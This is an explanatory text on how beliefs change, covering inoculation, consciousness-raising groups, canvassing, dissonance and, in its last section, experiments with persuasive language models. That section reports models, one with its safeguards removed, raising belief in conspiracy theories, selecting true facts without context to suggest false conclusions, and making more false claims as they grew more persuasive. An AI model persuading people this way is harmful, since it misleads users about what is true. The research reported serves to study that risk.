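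*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 3,832 participants, that tested an inoculation video about emotional language by showing it partway through a simulated feed. The video had essentially no effect on how people responded to real emotional tweets. It also failed when the feed contained invented posts that used a mix of manipulation techniques. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed came from the materials for testing emotional language, and the reduction was 0.16 standard deviations.

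The real tweets are a debatable test, because emotional language is often honest and sharing a moving true story is not a mistake. That objection doesn't apply to the mixed feed, whose posts were invented to be manipulative. However, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than labelling them as false did. So the lessons sometimes transfer to a feed, but nobody can yet reliably predict when.

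### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People can share less misinformation simply because they have started to distrust everything. Suppose a reader accepts 95 per cent of true headlines and 75 per cent of false ones. After playing a game about misinformation, she accepts 74 per cent of true headlines and 37 per cent of false ones. She seems to have become a better judge because the gap has grown from 20 points to 37, but greater distrust of all headlines could produce the same change.

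Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell true from false from her general readiness to accept headlines. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

where z converts a proportion to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Before the game, d′ is 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97. After it, d′ is 0.64 − (−0.33) = 0.97. She is no better at telling true headlines from false ones, only harder to convince of either. Higham and colleagues warn that researchers who compare average ratings can mistake such a shift for better judgement.

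Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of the inoculation games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* with a more flexible version of this method. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones.

Two larger analyses have since reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos helped people tell true items from false ones without making them more suspicious overall. Two of its authors had also worked on the YouTube videos. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, covered 30 experiments with 30,530 people. It found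 that neither inoculation nor media literacy training improved this ability overall, and that people became more likely to judge items false. It is hard to tell from the totals which analysis is right, because they draw on different sets of experiments and the result can depend on which true items researchers choose. The preprint did find that paying people improved their ability to tell true from false without making them more suspicious, so some people may be able to judge better than they usually bother to.

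### The backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to correct. They gave people mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it. Some of the other corrections did not backfire, and a second experiment did not reproduce the Iraq result among conservatives as a whole.

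Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested for the effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no correction that reliably produced it. The four researchers then together studied corrections of false claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate after they read a correction, but their opinion of him hardly changed.

People therefore often shift their views a little without changing sides, as they did in Coppock's experiments. A supporter who becomes less sure of a false claim has responded to the evidence, even if she still believes the claim and votes as before. Someone who hears only her objections could easily conclude that the correction had strengthened her belief. *Debunking* likewise finds that corrections have large effects but that much of the misinformation persists. Backfire may still happen to some people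 on some subjects, but that is not a good reason to withhold a correction.

### When resistance is reasonable

People can be right to reject an argument that they cannot answer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes experiments in which language models raised belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them, and lowered it when told to argue against them. Suppose a model can make a convincing case for 80 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones. A convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14, and should raise Dana's belief that the water is safe only from 0.60 to 0.63. She should give more weight to a laboratory figure that she can verify, whoever shows it to her.

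Resistance is an error when its cause has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. A leaflet's rudeness is weak evidence about arsenic in the water, so reactance is a poor way to judge whether the water is safe. Counterarguing is better, as long as Dana would raise the same objections to a test that found the water unsafe.

The right amount of general suspicion depends on how many falsehoods a person meets. If 90 of every 100 headlines are true, the reader would judge 88 correctly before playing the game and about 73 afterwards. If only 50 are true, her score would rise from 60 to about 68.

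## Consciousness raising and lived outcomes

Most of the defences people use against persuasion depend on someone else doing the persuading. Dana can leave the laboratory's report unread, look up who paid for it, or resent being told what to drink. It is harder for her to ignore, discredit or resent a rash on her own arm, or something she has just said about it herself. Activists and campaigners have tried to use this by asking people to talk about their own lives. People also learn from how things turn out, with or without a campaigner, though often less than one might expect.

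### How a consciousness-raising group worked

Consciousness raising took its modern form in New York Radical Women, a feminist group founded in 1967. In her 1973 talk *Consciousness-Raising*, Kathie Sarachild traces it to a remark by another member, Ann Forer, who said the group still had a lot to do in "raising our consciousness". As an example, Forer talked about how much she thought about being attractive. She described women playing dumb, always agreeing, dieting, and going without the glasses they needed. Sarachild had thought and read about the subject for years, but she still learned something from Forer's description.

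At the next meeting, Peggy Dobbins wanted to study the scientific literature on biological differences between men and women. Sarachild objected that opponents could always quote other studies, and that women could get everything they needed from their own lives. The group settled on discussing topics such as childhood, jobs and motherhood. Members could read whatever they liked, but they would test it against their own experience.

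In November 1968, Sarachild's *A Program for Feminist Consciousness-Raising* turned this into an outline that other groups could follow. Members first testify, either by answering a key question in turn or by speaking as things occur to them. Each woman describes an experience, how she felt at the time and how she feels about it now, and the others may cross-examine her. The group then compares the testimonies and looks for a "common root", even when women have had opposite experiences.

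Carol Hanisch, another member, described the sessions in a 1969 memo, which she later republished with a new introduction as *The Personal Is Political* (Hanisch, 2006). The questions included whether the women would prefer a boy, a girl or no children, and what happened to a relationship when the man earned more or less than the woman. Everyone answered from her own experience, and at the end the group tried to generalise.

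The comparison matters because each woman usually arrives with an explanation based on her own circumstances. Suppose one says she does all the housework because she is bad at standing up for herself, and another says she does it because her husband works longer hours. A third also does all the housework, although she is assertive and her husband is home all day. The first two explanations may be partly true, but neither fits the third marriage, so the group has a reason to look for something the marriages share.

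The programme also listed the fears that kept women from speaking or from accepting what they heard. A woman might lose her job or her husband if word got out, or might have to conclude that she had wasted her past, as Dana would if she decided her two years of campaigning had been a mistake. Sarachild asked groups to work out which fears were valid. (Friends who change their minds together each have less to lose.) She also insisted that nobody should have to promise action in advance, because women who expected to have to act on everything they said would stop being honest.

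### Freire's version

Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator, developed a related idea while teaching poor adults to read, when Brazilians had to be literate to vote. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1970) he called it *conscientização*, usually translated as critical consciousness. His classes started from "generative themes", images of the students' daily lives that stirred strong feelings. While learning to read, the students discussed why they lived that way and who benefited.

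Freire and the New York women both began with experience and looked for a social cause behind it. Freire's classes had a teacher, but he wanted teacher and learners to question each other. He also defined critical consciousness to include the ability to intervene in the world and change it. A tenant who understood why her landlord could raise the rent, but could do nothing about it, would not meet this definition. Critical consciousness is therefore more than a belief in the sense used here, and a questionnaire that mixes understanding with activism can't show which changed.

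Some of Freire's followers distinguish his method from consciousness raising, which they say may give people knowledge that someone chose beforehand. The New York women would have rejected this description of what they did.

### What pooled experience can show

Sarachild considered the method scientific and compared it to the seventeenth-century demand that scholars study nature instead of books. Redstockings (1969), a group that split from New York Radical Women, said it would question every generalisation and accept none that its members' experience did not confirm. Hanisch said the sessions had given her a political understanding that four years of reading and activism had not, and helped women stop blaming themselves.

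Pooling experience can indeed reveal what no single person could see. Suppose that one household in ten normally has someone with a rash, but that the figure would be five in ten if something local were causing it. Dana's own rash has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 in favour of a local cause. If she talks to five neighbours and finds that four of the six households have a rash, the ratio is

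(0.5⁴ × 0.5²) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9²) ≈ 193.

This depends on why the neighbours were in her kitchen. If she invited people because they had rashes, she could have found enough of them in any town, and she would learn almost nothing about a local cause from their testimony. The New York group had the same problem. Its members all considered themselves radicals, and Sarachild says they assumed that most women were like them. They may have been right, but they could not confirm it from the testimony of people who had chosen to join.

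Speaking in turn creates another problem, because each woman has heard the ones before her. People in Asch's experiments conformed much less when they wrote their answers down, so a group that wanted independent testimony could ask everyone to write a few lines before anyone spoke. Sarachild's programme neither mentions this nor rules it out.

Experience is also better evidence for some claims than for others. Sarachild correctly reasoned that because she and her friends had all played dumb for men, some women must be cleverer than men realise. But the same testimony can't show how many women do it, or whether men play dumb too. In Dana's kitchen, the four rashes suggest a shared cause, but it may not be the water, since the four families may all use the same washing powder.

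### Pressure inside the group

Critics object that a consciousness-raising group can pressure its members to adopt the same views. Sarachild's own programme lists "classic forms of resisting consciousness", which include excusing the oppressor and believing that one has found an adequate personal solution. A woman who says that her marriage is fair may be right, but the others can cite this list as a reason to discount her testimony. If they treat agreement as insight and disagreement as resistance, no testimony can count against their theory, so testimony in its favour is not evidence for it either.

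An account that Sarachild reprinted alongside her talk describes a three-day meeting in revolutionary China, held to educate young cadres about class. Participants discussed why the poor were poor and whether tenants should pay rent to landlords. By the third day, most had decided that tenants should not pay. People may have spoken from bitter experience, but the meeting was persuasion because the organisers had called it to teach a doctrine.

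Scott-Stevenson (2022), in *Haslanger's Method for (Un)Warranted Ideology Critique*, makes a related objection to the philosopher Sally Haslanger's attempt to specify when consciousness raising justifies a criticism of society. He argues that a group with false background assumptions could follow her method and arrive at an unwarranted criticism, even if nobody in the group bullies anyone. If Dana's neighbours all believe that the water company lies, they may sincerely interpret every rash and every clean test according to that belief.

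Haslanger (2020) separates the question of whether a criticism is justified from that of how to get people to recognise it. People believe things for many reasons besides good arguments, so a justified criticism may convince few of them. If a consciousness-raising session convinces a roomful of women, that shows the method can convince people, but their conclusion still needs its own support.

The advocate Sarachild replied that the aim had always been to produce truer generalisations, not to end them, and a chart accompanying her talk lists "preordained conclusions" as an error. Hanisch warned fellow activists against telling other women "you have to think like us". She wrote that when women outside the movement disagreed, activists assumed those women were apolitical and did not consider that the activists' own thinking might be wrong.

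New York Radical Women also changed its mind. Hanisch recalls that at first a majority would have demonstrated against marriage, make-up and housewives. After about ten months of discussion, she and others had concluded that women married, wore make-up and became housewives because their alternatives were bad, so attacking them made no sense. She credits the members who argued against this view with forcing its supporters to improve it.

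This is decent evidence that the group's shared position could change, although members may then have been expected to accept the new one. The groups had no official leaders, according to *Psychologization in and through the women's movement*, a history of the practice, but a majority can exert pressure without one. A fair test would be whether a woman who reported a happy, equal marriage could get the others to qualify a generalisation. Lobo, in *Consciousness-Raising*, describes continuing disputes among the method's supporters over how much shared identity it needs and whose word should carry authority.

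### Studies of the groups

By one estimate, 100,000 American women belonged to consciousness-raising groups in 1973, but researchers rarely measured what the groups did to their members' beliefs.

Follingstad, Robinson and Pugh (1977), in *Effects of Consciousness-Raising Groups on Measures of Feminism, Self-Esteem and Desirability*, came closest to an experiment. They randomly assigned 22 female undergraduates to one of two consciousness-raising groups, one meeting for a single 16-hour marathon and the other for two hours a week over eight weeks. Another 12 students answered the same questionnaires without joining a group. Members of both groups reported more feminist attitudes and behaviour afterwards, and still did at a follow-up. The two formats did not differ detectably. Compared with the students who joined neither group, the weekly group reported more change in behaviour and higher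 self-esteem, while the marathon group scored higher on a scale of attitudes towards women.

Those results are weak evidence. Students were randomly assigned to a format, but nothing in the published summary indicates that they were randomly assigned to join a group at all. With one group per format, a single forceful or likeable member could have produced much of the change. The participants also knew what the groups were for, so some may have reported feminist views out of politeness, as people do in many persuasion experiments.

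Rose Weitz questioned 73 women in Connecticut before and after they took part in consciousness raising, and observed three groups for 10 to 16 weeks (*Feminist consciousness raising, self-concept, and depression*, 1982). Afterward, the women tended to blame themselves less and outside circumstances more, and they may have gained a greater sense of control. Hanisch had predicted this. However, Weitz mentions no comparison group in her summary, and women who sign up when they are unhappy may feel better a few months later anyway.

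A national survey, *Factors Influencing Women's Participation In Consciousness-Raising Groups* (1983), found that most groups encouraged openness and discouraged members from dominating. The women's most important reason for joining was to examine women's roles and experiences. None of these studies tested Sarachild's claim that the method made members' beliefs more accurate.

### Deep canvassing

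Researchers have tested the exchange of personal stories much more rigorously in deep canvassing, in which campaigners go door to door and have long conversations with voters. Like consciousness raising, it involves asking people about their own lives and listening without judgement. But it is persuasion, since the canvasser arrives with a conclusion in mind. It also involves no group and no joint search for a cause.

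The research began with a 2014 paper in *Science*, in which Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that canvassing had large and lasting effects on support for same-sex marriage. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow then found irregularities in its data. Green asked for a retraction, and the journal withdrew the paper in 2015.

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports an experiment in South Florida. Fifty-six canvassers spoke to 501 voters for about ten minutes each, some about transgender people and the others about recycling. In the first group, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether that helped them understand what transgender people go through. These conversations reduced prejudice, which was still lower three months later. Support for a law against discrimination also rose,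 even after voters had seen opposing arguments. Canvassers who were not transgender were effective too.

The recycling conversations make this a much better test than the studies of consciousness-raising groups. Voters in both conditions had opened the door and talked to a friendly stranger, so neither willingness to talk nor the pleasure of company can explain the difference. But the other conversations combined arguments, listening and stories, any of which could have caused the difference.

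Kalla and Broockman separated some of these elements in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), which reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers only presented arguments, while others also exchanged stories with voters without judging what the voters said. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 SD, and the effect lasted at least four months.

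On a scale with an SD of 20 points, 0.08 SD is 1.6 points. Coppock and colleagues found shifts of about 8 points from reading an opinion piece, though on different issues and with people who had agreed to read something. Exchanging stories evidently shifts views slightly on subjects where people feel strongly. The first experiment also doesn't show whether it matters more that the voter tells a story, hears one, or notices that the canvasser isn't judging her.

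### Learning from outcomes

Dana could also learn about her water by drinking it. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with an error-correction rule:

new belief = old belief + a × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a is the learning rate, the fraction of the surprise by which the person shifts their estimate. Suppose Dana thinks there is only a 0.20 chance that she will feel well after a week of drinking tap water, and her learning rate is 0.2. She drinks it for three weeks and feels fine each week.

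| Week | Calculation | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.20) | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.49 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.49) | 0.59 |

The steps shrink because each success surprises her less than the last. A bad fourth week would lower her belief to 0.59 − 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.47. Her original doubt also counts for less with each outcome, and after ten it makes up only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of what she believes.

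A fixed learning rate suits a world that changes, because it gives recent weeks more weight than old ones. If the water never changes, Dana would do better to lower the rate as she gains experience. Using 1/2 for the second outcome, 1/3 for the third and so on gives the average of all outcomes so far. Someone with a hundred weeks of experience then hardly reacts to one bad week, like the engineer who had seen a hundred tests.

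### Why failure often leaves a belief standing

Outcomes are often a noisy guide to the belief in question. The rule tracks how often Dana feels well, not whether the water is safe. Suppose she would have a bad week one time in ten if the water were contaminated, and one time in twenty if it were not. Three good weeks then have a likelihood ratio of (0.95 / 0.90)³, or about 1.18, and should raise her belief that the water is safe from 0.20 to only 0.23. If she mistook "I feel well" for "the water is safe", her belief would rise to 0.59. Slow harms such as arsenic poisoning make the problem worse, because the illness that would correct her belief may not appear for years.

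People also have to decide what an outcome was an outcome *of*. After a bad week Dana might blame the fish she ate on Tuesday. Suppose she counts every success in full, but attributes three-quarters of each failure to something else. If half of her weeks are good, her belief will settle where an average success raises it as much as an average failure lowers it:

1 − b = 0.25 × b, so b = 0.80.

She will be 80 per cent confident in something that works half the time, and she will feel that she has learned it from experience. But sometimes shifting the blame is a real discovery. The women in Weitz's study came to blame themselves less, and Hanisch would say that they had previously blamed the wrong thing. A shift of blame is an insight rather than an excuse if the new cause also explains other outcomes.

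Excuses for a failed prediction can be logical, because a prediction usually rests on more than one belief. Say Dana is 90 per cent sure that the tap water causes her rash, and 60 per cent sure that her new filter removes whatever is responsible. If both beliefs are true, the rash should clear up, and otherwise it should stay. It stays. The chance of that was 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, of which 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 comes from cases where the water causes the rash but the filter doesn't work. Her belief about the water therefore falls only from 0.90 to 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78, while her belief in the filter falls from 0.60 to 0.13.

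Dana has made no mistake so far, but she would if she never checked the filter. If a technician finds that it works perfectly, then in this simplified example the water can no longer be the cause, and she should give up the belief entirely. If she says instead that the technician works for the company, and later that the rash takes a year to fade, she is adding assumptions that only protect her belief. Each one makes her theory less likely, because more things have to be true at once.

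### Assigning people an experience

Experiences outside the laboratory are rarely assigned at random, so their effects are hard to isolate. A person who switches to bottled water may change her soap in the same week, and a person who befriends someone of another religion was probably fairly tolerant already. A few researchers have solved this problem by assigning experiences randomly.

Before the 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave Israeli voters either Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). A comparison group received no assets, and the experiment included no political messages. The voters who had traded were more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process, less opposed to concessions for peace, and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. According to Jha and Shayo, the traders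 did not simply vote to protect their holdings.

The outcome was a real vote, though the voters reported it themselves. It is less clear how they learned. They may have learned from their gains and losses, as the error-correction rule implies, or having money at stake may have led them to read the financial news and learn from that. A person could also learn that conflict is expensive without coming to trust the other side.

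In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers who had been driven from their homes by the Islamic State to either all-Christian teams or teams that included Muslims. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later.

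Little changed away from football. The players from mixed teams were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not shift consistently. A season with three or four good teammates is evidence about those teammates and perhaps about other footballers, but a player who remembered who had driven him out might reasonably doubt that it was much evidence about Mosul. Mousa's results look much like the weakening of learned responses that Hovland studied in his dissertation.

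### Dissonance and self-persuasion

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to reduce it. If Dana tells a neighbour that the water is fine while believing that it isn't, she can't easily take back the remark, so she may come to believe it. She is less likely to do so if someone paid her well to say it, because the money explains why she said it.

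Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959. They had students do an extremely dull task, then offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. The students later rated the task from −5 to +5. The average rating was 1.35 among those offered $1, −0.05 among those offered $20, and −0.45 among those who had told no lie. Kelman's pupils had similarly changed most when the reward for agreeing was unlikely. But Festinger and Carlsmith had only 20 students in each group.

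Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay against their own view and told some of them that they were free to refuse. On Festinger's theory, students who felt free should change their views more, since they have no one else to hold responsible for the essay. Daryl Bem made the same prediction without relying on discomfort. He argued that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, and that an essay written under orders is no evidence of what its writer believes.

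In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a test of this procedure, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Students who had been told they could refuse ended up with much the same attitudes as students who had not been told this. However, both groups agreed more with the position they had defended than did students who had written about a neutral subject.

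The first finding is a serious problem for both the theory and Bem's alternative, because choice was supposed to make the difference. A sample this large would probably have revealed an effect close in size to those in the early studies. Dissonance may still occur in situations more uncomfortable than writing an essay for a psychologist.

The second finding fits self-persuasion, in which people are influenced by their own arguments. Greenwald and Albert's students had also moved towards the side they argued for. In another experiment, students who expected to defend the opposite view judged arguments from both sides about equally sound, while those who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments that favoured it. Their opinions shifted towards the assigned side even though they wrote nothing. Agreeing to argue a case may therefore persuade people mainly by getting them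 to look fairly at reasons they would otherwise reject. This could also happen when a woman answers a question in a consciousness-raising group, though nobody has tested it there.

### When Prophecy Fails and its critics

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, provides the most famous evidence that people can keep a belief after events plainly contradict it. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The three psychologists and their assistants joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when no flood came, members who had given up jobs and possessions became more committed and began seeking converts, although they had previously avoided publicity.

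Thomas Kelly disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly unsealed archival papers. He reports that the group had tried to win converts well before the date, that Martin recanted, and that the members soon gave up their beliefs and drifted apart. He also accuses the researchers of interfering, writing that they fabricated psychic messages and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to triggering the climactic events. Kelly concludes that the psychologists knew their central claims were false.

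That last charge is about what three men knew seventy years ago, and other historians have yet to examine the papers as closely. But the book was weak evidence even before the archive opened. It described one small group, and undercover observers made up a good share of the people at some meetings, so it could not show what the believers would have done if left alone. If Kelly is right about the sequence of events, Martin's followers did roughly what the error-correction rule predicts when an outcome is too clear to explain away.

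## What experiments with persuasive language models have found

Dorothy Martin predicted a flood on a specific date, so her followers could see for themselves that it had not come. Most conspiracy theories make no such dated prediction, so there is little except argument to correct them. Many psychologists doubted that argument could work, because they thought people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy needs that evidence doesn't address, such as the need for certainty or for feeling unusual.

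### Arguing against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had rarely seen evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing. A large language model, software that writes text and can draw on a vast store of published writing, can reply to whatever reason a person gives. In their experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them of it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory for three rounds with some participants, chosen at random, and chatted about something unrelated with the rest. All participants knew they were talking to a machine.

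Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of treated people ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect showed no sign of fading after two months. It was only about 6 points among people who considered the theory most important to their view of the world, so something like a need to believe may well reduce the effect of evidence, though it did not eliminate it.

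The exact figures are less certain than they first seemed. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis did not apply the participant screening rules as the article described. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released in September 2026, include 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The main result still holds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the drop lasted two months.

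The model's replies were also patient and attentive, so the facts it gave may not fully explain the effect. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people that varied the conversation in eight ways. The effect persisted under most of these changes. Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations also reduced belief when people thought the AI was a human.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on theories so new that hardly any rebuttals had been published, unlike those about the moon landings, which have been rebutted for decades. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they studied 1,514 believers in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The chatbot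 questioned people's reasoning, admitted when nobody yet knew the answer, and still reduced belief. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that the method also worked on theories with much older roots in religious and ethnic prejudice.

### Arguing for them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* tested whether it is harder for a model to talk people into a conspiracy theory than out of one, as it should be if true arguments are more persuasive. The participants were unsure about a theory, so their belief could move either way. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points on average when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour, but the difference in size was not statistically significant.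 The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, did about as well in both directions.

The experiment had no control group without a persuasive conversation, because the beliefs of such groups had hardly changed in earlier studies of this kind. The averages also don't show that belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but in only 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the misled group's belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started.

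In a further experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. Part of the reason arguing for a theory had less effect was that, in some conversations, the model began listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it stuck to its task, it kept more than half of its earlier effect by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out the context, which a reader can't detect by checking each fact.

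True arguments therefore had some advantage, but it was small when the model was free to make up claims. People seem to respond to claims that look like facts, and they can do little during a conversation to check which ones are true.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the models to find out what made them persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared people whose model argued for a position with people who had no persuasive conversation.

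| Change | Extra persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

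The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's view would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. This raised the effect of a small model that runs on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations did not detectably change how persuasive they were.

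Personal information added very little to persuasion, even when the model was given a user's age, politics and stated reasons. This need not conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which the model answered each believer's own reasons, because any model in a conversation can respond to what the person has just written. The comparison measures how much prior information about the user adds to that. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They also found no clear gain from interaction meant to make people elaborate, whereas the British experiments found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

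The models also received one of eight instructions, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than that simple instruction, and so was deep canvassing, which had worked for people canvassing door to door.

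These results led Hackenburg and colleagues to count the fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, a measure called claim density. Instructions that raised claim density also tended to raise persuasion, by about 0.30 points per claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions to compare, the margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the experiments, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion.

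### More claims, less accuracy

Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimate that a model combining the most persuasive features would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

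The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, less persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The false claims probably appear because a model told to keep producing facts runs short of good ones.

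Persuasive models can also make more false claims for one side of an argument than for the other. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian or Polish election of 2025. Even voters who preferred the other candidate moved towards the one the model supported, and the effects were larger than studies of video advertising usually find. Views of a candidate are often tied to party loyalty, which makes them harder to change than views on a policy few people have thought about. According to Nature Asia (2025), two commentators on the study warned that such models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful, because they have more information about some things than others.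 The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which few voters would know in a real campaign.

### Against people who persuade for a living

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), compared a model's persuasiveness with that of people. Participants took a quiz for money while a partner, either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushed them towards one of two answers. When the partner argued for the right answer, participants followed the model's advice 89 per cent of the time and the human's 85 per cent. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 46 and 35 per cent. The model's influence weakened during the quiz as participants found out how unreliable it was. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction.

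Experienced debaters did about as well as a language model in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Twenty of them argued against Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates, and independent raters judged the model the winner in 51 per cent. Raters found the model clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing and no better on evidence. An expert opponent answered the model's claims in these debates, whereas a member of the public who chats with a model has to answer them alone.

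The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten policy issues by text with a human or one of several leading models. They rated their attitude to the issue before and after the conversation, and did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

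The human persuaders included laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. In the first experiment the AI systems beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI average.

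The debaters then received coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied their own results and saw what it would have written at important moments. They still lost to it by 4.1 points. In the third experiment, professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, lost by 5.9 points.

The second experiment also included a handicapped AI that had to write at roughly the length and speed of a debater.

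| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

With those limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Its conversations had as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, so people leaving early does not explain why it lost its lead. Any advantage the models have in wording or tact was evidently too small to detect here, at least against coached debaters.

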